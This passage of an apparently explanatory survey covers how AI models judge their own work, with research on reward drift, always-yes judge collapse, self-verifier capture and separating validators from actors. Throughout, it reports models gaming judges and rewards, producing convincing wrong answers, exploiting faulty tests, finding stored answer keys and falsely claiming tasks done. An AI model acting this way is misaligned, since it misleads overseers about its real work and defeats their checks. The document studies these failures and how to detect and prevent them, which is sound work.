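1. The model answers the question again without seeing the first answer, which produces a rival.
2. Without the image, it turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question. If the answers were "left lung" and "right lung", for example, the question might be on which side the shadow lies.
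3. In a fresh context, it answers that question from the image, without seeing either answer.
4. It then matches this observation to one of the two answers, without knowing which came first. If the observation supports the rival, the software withdraws the pass.

The table compares the methods on the same medical answers, averaged over models and datasets. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

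| Method | Wrong answers passed | Right answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-validation | 73% | 84% |
| Solve again and compare | 90% | 95% |
| State expectations first | 59% | 74% |
| MirageCheck | 40% | 62% |

Solving the problem again was the most lenient method, as expected if models repeat their errors. Stating expectations first helped less than it had with web agents, perhaps because these errors came more from misreading the image than from forgetting what to check. MirageCheck was best at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it rejected 38% of the right ones and needed about nine model calls per answer.

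When models revised their answers over five rounds using their own ordinary verdicts, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck's verdicts, it ended at 41.3%. The better check prevented the decline but barely raised accuracy, since a model that learns its answer is wrong still needs to know the right one.

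## What happens when a model is trained on its own verdicts

A lenient validator does more harm as a source of reward than as a final check. Used as a reward, it teaches the model to produce whatever it passes, including wrong work, rather than just letting through one piece of wrong work at a time.

### How reward rises while accuracy stands still

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and the validator passes 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The average reward is the share of answers that pass:

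$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.54.$$

The 30% pass rate is an average over different kinds of wrong answers. Perhaps a third of them are convincing and pass 90% of the time, while the rest never pass. Training then reinforces convincing wrong answers as strongly as right ones. If the model learns to make all its wrong answers convincing, the average reward rises to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.90, while accuracy stays at 40%.

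| | At the start | After drift | If the model had really improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Wrong answers passed | 30% | 90% | – |
| Reward | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Passed answers that are right | 67% | 40% | 100% |

A team that tracks only the reward can't tell the last two columns apart.

A final check on a single answer has no such effect, because the verdict doesn't change what the model writes. Picking the best-rated of several answers has an effect closer to that of training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them itself. With one program per problem, the rate at which the model passed its own programs exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points. When the model picked from all 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the true success rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

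Picking the best of $n$ answers still limits how far a model's output can shift, and training has no such limit. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) cites a bound on this shift: the Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 answers. Selection can also return only what the model already produces, whereas training can make a rare mistake common. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that models first exploited the flaw with the highest product of two rates, how often the models produced it and how often the judge accepted it. This happened only on hard questions, where an accepted exploit may be the only rewarded attempt in its group.

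### A model marking its own arithmetic

Zhou also measured the drift during training, using school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each question, judged them without seeing the answer key, and was trained to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The required short answer format suppressed its reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Zhou used the answer key only to measure accuracy.

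After two rounds, the pass rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy had gone from 21% to 20%. In one of the three runs, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 65% to 91%. The original, untrained judge also passed more of the trained model's wrong answers, so the answers had become more convincing. They were neatly laid out but had faulty arithmetic, and their length hadn't increased.

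In a control experiment, the same training with the answer key as the reward raised accuracy by about 3 points and did not inflate the pass rate. The inflation therefore came from the model's verdicts, not from the training method.

The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so reward can't drift as far when the model is wrong less often. With full reasoning, the model was right 84% of the time before training, and the gap afterwards was under 9 points. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, reward drifted in only three of five runs, where the pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy. In the other two, the pass rate did not rise.

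The method of judging also affected how many wrong answers the model passed. In another version, the model solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer and passed only answers that matched its own. It passed none of about 380 wrong answers over three training runs, but accuracy still didn't improve. This judge had a large advantage because it could solve 93% of the problems, compared with about 20% for the same model answering in the short format. The medical models that Jin and colleagues tested had no such advantage, and solving the question again made them more lenient.

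### Soft-SVeRL

If the judge shares its weights with the model being trained, as in Agent0-VL, training can change the verdicts along with the answers. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a model that learned to follow written instructions and also judged whether it had followed them. An instruction might be to write exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel". Another model, DeepSeek-R1, turned each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions in advance. The more items the trained model judged satisfied, the higher its reward.

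Researchers give two reasons why training a model on its own verdicts is unstable. Its priors as generator and judge are correlated, so it can miss the same errors in both roles. The judge may also be most overconfident about the responses the model produces most readily, so good results on a fixed test set don't guarantee good verdicts on the model's own output.

The other is gradient coupling, which arises because one set of weights serves both roles. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model's responses with weights $\theta$, $r_\theta(y)$ for its own score for response $y$, and $J(\theta)$ for the average reward. When training changes the weights to $\theta'$, the change in reward has two parts:

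$$J(\theta') - J(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta'}}[r_\theta(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r_\theta(y)]}_{\text{different responses}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta'}}[r_{\theta'}(y) - r_\theta(y)]}_{\text{different verdicts on the same responses}}.$$

When a model is trained on its own verdicts, its measured reward can rise because its outputs change or because it judges them differently. Only the change in outputs can reflect better work, but the measured reward combines both effects. With a fixed judge, the second effect is zero. Agent0-VL's tool checks reduce the risk that reward rises without better work, but don't remove it.

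The end point is what Dash and colleagues call "always-yes collapse", in which the judge marks nearly every item as satisfied, whether or not it is. Bad responses then get the same reward as good ones, so the model has nothing left to learn from.

The main test was IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements an ordinary program can check. Without safeguards, the model's score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400, which the researchers describe as consistent with always-yes collapse. Another of their runs suggests that the score fell because the model and its judge shared weights. When the untrained model served as a fixed judge, the score was 73.8% after 200 steps, almost unchanged. But that run was half as long, and the score might have fallen later with a fixed judge too.

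Dash and colleagues added four safeguards:

- **Repeated votes:** the model judges each item several times, which reduces random error in the reward.
- **Labelled examples:** the model also trains as a judge on responses whose correct verdicts are known.
- **Replayed examples:** it trains on its own recent responses too, using its votes as labels. An item counts as satisfied if at least 75% of votes are "yes" and as failed if at most 37.5% are. Training ignores anything in between.
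- **A penalty for approval:** if a response fails any item, training lowers the probability of the "yes" votes it received.

The table compares the results, including runs with separate judges.

| Judge during training | Steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9% |
| Itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Itself, labelled examples, 3 votes, strong penalty | 100 | 74.8% |
| The same with a weaker penalty | 100 | 75.6% |
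| Replayed examples added | 100 | 76.3% |
| 8 votes instead of 3 | 100 | 77.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, a separate model | 200 | 82.4% |
| A program that checks the rules | 200 | 87.2% |

With all the safeguards, the model gained about 3 points over its starting score, compared with 8.5 for training with a separate model as judge. The differences between neighbouring rows are small for a test of this size. A larger problem is that the runs with safeguards stopped at step 100, whereas the reported collapse was at step 400. These runs show that a model can improve for a while when trained on its own verdicts, but not that the safeguards prevent a later collapse.

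The penalty also discourages correct "yes" votes, such as the two that a response deserves when it satisfies two of three items. This may be why the stronger version did worse.

These results all come from one model, Command R7B (about 7 billion parameters), following text instructions. The study included no images, tools or agent tasks. The method also relies on outside help, since it needs labelled examples and checklists from another model.

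### Exploiting a judge and changing it

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, measured the effect of shared weights more directly. They trained a model that generates images and judges whether they match their prompts. The judge's weights changed with the generator's in one version and stayed fixed in the other. In both versions, the model's scores for its own images rose while scores from three outside models fell.

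On GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, the version with the fixed judge lost 7.6 points and the version with shared weights lost 9.4. The images still looked plausible but matched their prompts less well. For example, a white truck had become a van. Most of the damage therefore came from the model exploiting flaws the judge already had, much as a coding agent had exploited a faulty test of a robot's reach.

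Both judges also scored the same set of good and bad images throughout training. The fixed judge consistently ranked a good image above a bad one about 81% of the time. The shared judge's accuracy fell from 81% to 63%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The judge became less reliable as the generator changed, even though the judge's weights were frozen. The correlation between its scores and the outside scores fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Retraining the judge on its own labels brought only brief recoveries, each weaker than the last. The repair that worked included outside scores for about one image in 16.

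Some methods replace the judge with agreement among a model's own answers. These methods can therefore learn from wrong pseudolabels, and they drift in a similar way. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites cases in which the reward kept rising as accuracy fell. In the most extreme cases, the model ended up giving the same answer to every problem. In the paper's own experiments, collapse became more severe with larger training sets.

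### Score drift without training

Scores can also drift when the model's weights don't change. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using a loop much like Self-Refine. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, one copy of a model scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. Both copies had the same scoring guide, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style.

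The researchers recruited 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays using the same guide. Three people scored each essay, and nobody scored two versions from the same series. Another copy of the model scored each version without access to the earlier conversation.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar. Scores from the copy of the judge without the conversation stayed close to the human ones, so using a model as judge doesn't by itself explain the inflation.

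Pan and colleagues then varied how many earlier rounds the writer and judge received. The gap was clear when both received one round and larger when both received three. When one received one round and the other three, the gap was not statistically significant. The gap therefore seemed to depend more on sharing context than on having a long one. The researchers suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the scoring guide in the same way, but they did not test this directly. With only 23 essays per setting, they could also have missed a smaller gap.

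The effect was weaker in GPT-4, and human ratings of its essays rose in the later rounds. No one appears to have directly repeated the essay experiment on newer models, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains.

Related failures have appeared in systems that rewrite prompts automatically. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that revised a judge's instructions to bring its code-quality scores closer to reference scores. One revision replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the software recorded a default of 3 out of 5 every time. This happened to reduce the average error from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the program kept the revision.

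### What a training team can monitor

Testing on new questions doesn't expose this drift if the same judge marks them. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the reward on held-out questions rose along with the training reward. That is evidence that the model hadn't just memorised the training questions, but both rewards would also rise if it had only learned what the judge scores highly. The paper acknowledges that it had not measured how closely the judge's marks matched people's.

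A team therefore needs two kinds of work whose correct verdicts are known. One is a fixed set of right and wrong answers, judged again at every checkpoint to check whether the judge has changed. The team can't use this set to detect when a model is exploiting a judge that stays the same. Chen and Pan's fixed judge kept ranking test images equally well while the generator got worse. To detect this, the team also needs the other kind, fresh samples of the model's current work, which it has to label itself.

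Evaluation on the fresh samples should track accuracy separately from the share of wrong answers that the model accepts. In the example at the start of this section, accuracy stays at 40% while false acceptances rise from 30% to 90%, a drift that doesn't show up in the reward. A small sample is enough to detect a change that large. With 50 wrong answers, the margin of error around 30% is about 13 points, and with 200 it is about 6. The labelled answers have to stay out of training, or the model may learn those cases without improving on others.

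The measured rates can also correct the reward, but only while they remain accurate. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained desktop agents on a separate vision-language model's verdicts. If $e_-$ is the share of failed runs passed and $e_+$ the share of successful runs rejected, the corrected reward for a verdict $v$ of 1 or 0 is

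$$\hat r = \frac{v - e_-}{1 - e_+ - e_-}.$$

With the starting rates from the earlier example, the corrected score averages (0.54 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.4, which is the true accuracy. But if false acceptances rise to 90% and the team keeps using the old rates, the score averages (0.90 − 0.3)/0.6 = 1.0, even if the true accuracy is still 0.4. Sumyk and Kosovan warn that the rates may shift as the agent improves.

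The agents improved even when trained on uncorrected verdicts. With a separate agent trained for each operating system, success on OSWorld rose from 28.3% to 41.8% without the correction and to 43.2% with it. The correction raised success more on the Windows and macOS benchmarks, but these gains are hard to attribute to removing bias, because for each agent the formula only shifts and rescales the reward and doesn't change which runs earn more. The difference may come from the size of the training updates or from chance.

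For agents that work on a screen, a team can test the evaluator on constructed cases with known answers. *UI-Mate* (2026) alters a successful end state so that it looks plausible but is wrong, and the evaluator should reject it. It also builds a different but valid result, which the evaluator should accept. Both tests matter because an evaluator that rejects everything would pass the first.

Wahi adds "canary" cases that an agent can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score suggests cheating. In one of the systems described, agents found stored answer keys and passed every test, although their true success rate was 68%.

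## How far separating the validator from the actor helps

If a model judges its own work unreliably, a developer can have something else judge it. Each degree of separation between the validator and the actor can remove some sources of error but leaves others.

| Validator | What it can remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | slips that show up on rereading | commitment to earlier reasoning, leniency, blind spots |
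| Same model, fresh context | the influence of the earlier conversation | leniency, blind spots |
| Different model | blind spots the second model doesn't share | leniency, errors that both models miss |
| Program or instrument | leniency and misperception | anything its condition doesn't cover, mistakes in the condition |

Giving the validator a fresh context can make a large difference. In a fresh context, the model behind Codex rejected most of Codex's false claims about robot tasks. But this helps less if the validator relies on work that contains the mistake, as when models wrote tests from faulty code. Even an answer computed by a program can be wrong if a model misread the chart that supplied the numbers.

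A separate validator also needs evidence. A different model that reads only the agent's final message can't tell whether a file exists, while the agent could find out by listing the directory.

### Ten ways to review the same work

Song compared the first three degrees in one experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. In separate sessions, it planted five errors in each, such as a wrong fact or a contradiction, 150 in total. Claude then reviewed the work in four ways, and three models from other developers reviewed it with and without the original request. These ten conditions had 90 sessions each. Software matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors by location and keywords.

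The table gives percentages. F1 combines the two columns before it into one score, which is high only when both are.

| Reviewer | Original request visible | Planted errors found | Findings that matched an error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | yes | 28.3 | 26.2 | 27.1 |
| Claude, same conversation, second pass | yes | 22.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| Claude, new session as a sub-agent | yes | 21.8 | 27.4 | 23.8 |
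| Claude, new session | no | 27.1 | 31.5 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 20.0 | 35.1 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | 23.9 | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 24.9 | 30.6 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 29.3 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 38.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 39.8 | 27.5 | 32.1 |

The second pass in the same conversation was significantly worse than Claude's review in a new session, and no other condition differed significantly from that review. A new session on its own made almost no difference. This may be because Claude planted the errors outside the original conversation, which therefore probably contained no reasoning in their favour. Because the errors were deliberate, the experiment also can't show whether a model misses mistakes it made through ignorance.

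In the clearest result, two new Claude sessions together found 64 of 150 errors, while one Claude session and one GPT-5.4 session found 85. However, a single GPT-5.4 session found 64, as many as the two Claude sessions. On the 29 items with complete data, two GPT-5.4 sessions found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, but the difference was not significant. Much of the mixed pair's advantage may therefore have come from adding a better reviewer. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only from 85 to 87.

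Song also measured overlap: of the errors that at least one of two reviews found, the share that both found.

| Pair of reviews | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Claude in two new sessions | 52.2% |
| Claude in a new session and in the same conversation | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.4 in two sessions | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash in two sessions | 55.1% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 46.1% |
| Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% |

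Claude found much the same errors whether or not it had the earlier conversation, while other models found somewhat different ones. Different detection rates could explain some of this lower overlap. The models also missed more of the same errors than they would have by chance. In the mixed pair above, both reviews missed the same 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were independent.

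Using a different model as the reviewer also introduces its own false alarms. Other models reported 1,995 findings that matched no planted error, and a keyword search classed 136 of them as complaints that a tool or feature did not exist. The tool or feature may have been missing from the reviewer's training data.

Song tentatively concludes that a second model helps when the aim is to find as many errors as possible. A single review by a strong outside model scored highest, but not by a significant margin, and a lightweight outside model had no advantage over the original one. The best choice may also depend on the work, since new Claude sessions scored highest on code and the outside models scored higher on tutorials.

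Even this result is provisional. The main comparison used Claude's best run, which found 56 errors, while its other two runs found 37 and 29. In the best run, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, but the matching software looked for Korean keywords, so it may have missed some correct findings. When Song repeated the comparison of pairs on older public data, the mixed pair had no detectable advantage.

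### Similar models pass each other's errors

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested many more combinations. They had 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, solve problems from nine benchmarks and judge solutions. Their measure, verifier gain, is

$$\text{gain} = \Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) - \Pr(\text{right}).$$

This measure estimates how much accuracy would rise if the solver kept trying until the validator passed an answer. For the first checks of the command-line agents described earlier, the estimated gain was about 20 points.

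Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers, somewhat larger when they judged other models from the same family, and largest when they judged models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of their own and their family's wrong answers, but slightly fewer of those from other families. In a closer test of 12 models, validators accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions resembled their own.

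The strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

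These comparisons also mix the effect of using a different model as the validator with the effect of using a stronger one. A strong model that judges models from other families is often judging weaker ones, and it may be able to spot their mistakes because it can solve the problem itself. When it judges its own wrong answers, it has just failed to solve the problem.

Software in daily use shows a similar pattern. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's code reviewer, which runs on the same underlying model as Codex, the agent that writes much of the code. The reviewer found a smaller share of known problems in Codex's code than in code written by people. Its comments led to a change 46% of the time on Codex's code and 53% of the time on people's code. The reviewer may miss the kinds of errors Codex makes because they share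 a model, but the bugs in Codex's code may also be subtler.

Giving the reviewer better evidence helped even without a different model. The reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole project and run code than when it read only the changed lines.

### What a cheap validator lets through

Many companies save money with a cascade, in which a cheap model answers every query and a validator decides which answers to send to an expensive model. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured how many wrong answers the validator fails to catch. They used mathematics problems and withheld the correct answers from the validator, using them only for scoring. Qwen2.5 models of various sizes attempted the problems, and OpenAI models judged the solutions.

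| Solver | Validator | Problems | Wrong answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GPT-4o mini | school mathematics | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o mini | school mathematics | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o mini | harder mathematics | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 mini | harder mathematics | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 | harder mathematics | 5% |

GPT-4o mini accepted about half of the larger solvers' errors, even though it comes from a different developer. A different model is therefore not enough as a validator if it is too weak to follow the solver's work. The same validator also becomes less useful as the solver improves, because the remaining errors are harder to spot.

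The solver's mistakes explain most of the cost that Rajput and colleagues attribute to a stronger validator. They argue that a stronger validator cancels the savings, because GPT-4.1 sent 46% of the harder problems to the expensive model. But 39% of the solver's answers were wrong, so even a perfect validator would have sent that many. The rest of the cost came from GPT-4.1 wrongly rejecting roughly 15% of the right answers.

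In another experiment, the 7B solver was trained on corrections of answers that GPT-4o mini had rejected. The validator's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate varied between 14% and 32%. Each training setup was run only once, so the exact path could differ in another run, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The training made the solver worse with every teacher tested, including a larger Qwen model.

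That teacher provided the paper's only test of a validator and solver from the same model family. Every validator came from OpenAI, so the claim that validators would pass more errors from related solvers is a prediction, although Lu and colleagues did measure this pattern.

The paper's "error floor" is also a conjecture. If the solver starts with a share $q_0$ of wrong answers and the validator passes a share $\beta_0$ of them, training on rejected answers gives the solver no direct signal about the ones that passed. Users would therefore keep receiving wrong answers at a rate of up to about $q_0\beta_0$, or 20% with hypothetical rates of 40% and 50%. In a simulation with a simple classifier, the formula gave 33%, but the actual rate settled at 25% because learning from rejected answers also fixed some of the wrong answers that had passed. The prediction remains untested with language models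 because no training run with one improved the solver.

Four validators together lowered the simulated rate to 14%, but the simulation had each validator miss errors independently of the others. The models in Song's experiment missed many of the same errors, so four real validators would probably lower the rate less.

### An evaluator that uses the application

Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, describes a system built at Anthropic that gives a separate evaluator its own evidence. Three agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.5 in the first version, build a web application:

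1. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification.
2. Before each stage of work, a generator proposes what it will build and how to test it. An evaluator reviews the proposal, and they revise it until they agree.
3. The generator writes the code.
4. The evaluator opens the running application in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. It also tests the server and the database.
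5. The evaluator grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the stage fails and the generator receives a list of faults.

Agreeing on the tests in advance serves the same purpose as stating expectations first: the evaluator can't fit its criteria to the finished work.

In one comparison, a single agent and the three agents each built a program for making retro video games. The single agent finished in 20 minutes for $9, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The three agents took six hours and cost $200, and produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, although a high wall blocked part of the level. The level editor alone had 27 agreed criteria. The evaluator found, for example, that the tool for filling a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the user started and stopped dragging.

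The evaluator did not work well at first. It found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious features. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs, found verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. It still missed some bugs in less accessible features. In his experience, making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

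With the newer Opus 4.6, he dropped the separate stages and had the evaluator test the application only after each full build. On tasks the model could already do reliably, the evaluator was now an unnecessary expense. It still helped with a harder task, building a music production program, where it found that the record button switched on and off without recording any sound.

That run cost $124.70. The three evaluations cost $10.39, or 8% of the total, and the two rounds of further building that followed them cost $42.77. Most of the added expense therefore came from acting on the evaluations rather than running them.

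This is a developer's account of a few runs, which he judged largely by using the results himself. The game comparison also doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect. The planner had turned the request into 16 features, far more than the single agent attempted, so some of the $200 went toward building a bigger program.

### A checker that may answer "uncertain"

A validator with only two verdicts has to guess when the evidence is unclear. *ProactiveVLA* (Tian, Luo and colleagues, 2026) allows a third. Its simulated robot explores a scene by setting itself small goals, such as opening a drawer, and stores what it learns for later tasks, so a wrong verdict could make it store a false lesson.

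The checker runs separately from the planning agent and does not know the benchmark's goal. It receives the proposed task, the agent's claim about the result, images from before and after the action, and the results that the robot's tools returned. It then gives one of three verdicts on each part of the task:

- **Passed:** the images clearly show the claimed change.
- **Failed:** the evidence contradicts the claim or clearly shows that something was not completed.
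- **Uncertain:** an object blocks the view, an image is missing, or the evidence doesn't settle the question.

The whole task passes only if every part does. The checker is instructed not to accept a tool's report of success, or the robot's contact with an object, as proof. For example, if the robot touches a stove knob and nothing visibly changes, the verdict can't be "passed". The agent must then keep trying while it has actions left, and change its approach after a failure.

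The checker reads the agent's claim and could defer to it, so it is not fully isolated. Tian and colleagues do not report how often its verdicts were right or how the system performed without it. The robot succeeded in 76.4% of test runs, compared with 72.1% for an earlier system, but the two also differed in what they practised and remembered, so the checker's contribution is unknown.

### When another check is worth its cost

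More checking can catch more errors, but it costs money and can send people after faults that don't exist. Trębacz and colleagues weigh these effects for each comment their reviewer might make: the saving if the comment is right, minus the cost of checking it and the expected damage if it is wrong. For a validator that judges every candidate, a similar calculation is

$$\text{net benefit} = w\,d\,L - c - (1-w)\,f\,A.$$

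Here $w$ is the share of candidates that are wrong, $d$ is the share of those that the validator detects, and $L$ is the loss avoided by catching an error. Each check adds a loss of $c$. The validator also flags a share $f$ of correct candidates, and each false alarm adds a loss of $A$.

In this invented example, 20 of every 100 candidates are wrong, and each false alarm wastes $5 of someone's time. A fresh session of the same model costs $0.10 per check, catches half of the errors and flags 5% of the correct work. A stronger model that operates the application costs $2 per check, catches 75% of the errors and flags 15% of the correct work. The table applies these numbers to a misplaced button, which costs $10 to fix later, and to overwritten customer records, which cost $5,000 to restore.

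| Per 100 candidates | Fresh session | Stronger model using the application |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 10 | 15 |
| False alarms | 4 | 12 |
| Cost of checks and false alarms | $30 | $260 |
| Net benefit, misplaced button | $70 | −$110 |
| Net benefit, overwritten records | $49,970 | $74,740 |

For the button, the cheap check is worthwhile and the thorough one loses money. For the records, the thorough check is worth almost $25,000 more than the cheap one. The two checks break even when a failure costs $46. If the agent improves until only 2% of its candidates are wrong, the break-even cost rises to $478, because the thorough check then catches fewer errors, costs the same and raises slightly more false alarms. This fits Rajasekaran's experience with the newer model. The calculation assumes that catching an error prevents the whole loss, which is true if the agent stops and reports the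 problem but not if it attempts a repair and fails.

Companies already adjust their checks to the situation. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system that assigns two agents to changes of up to ten lines and at least seven to large or security-sensitive ones. A single warning does not block a change. OpenAI likewise accepts that its reviewer will miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that bothers them too often. When it trains models to write code, it accepts more false alarms to catch as many mistakes as possible.

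In the example with customer records, the thorough check still misses five errors per 100 candidates, at a cost of $25,000. It may therefore be worth adding a program that compares the records before and after each change, or requiring a person's approval before the agent saves anything.
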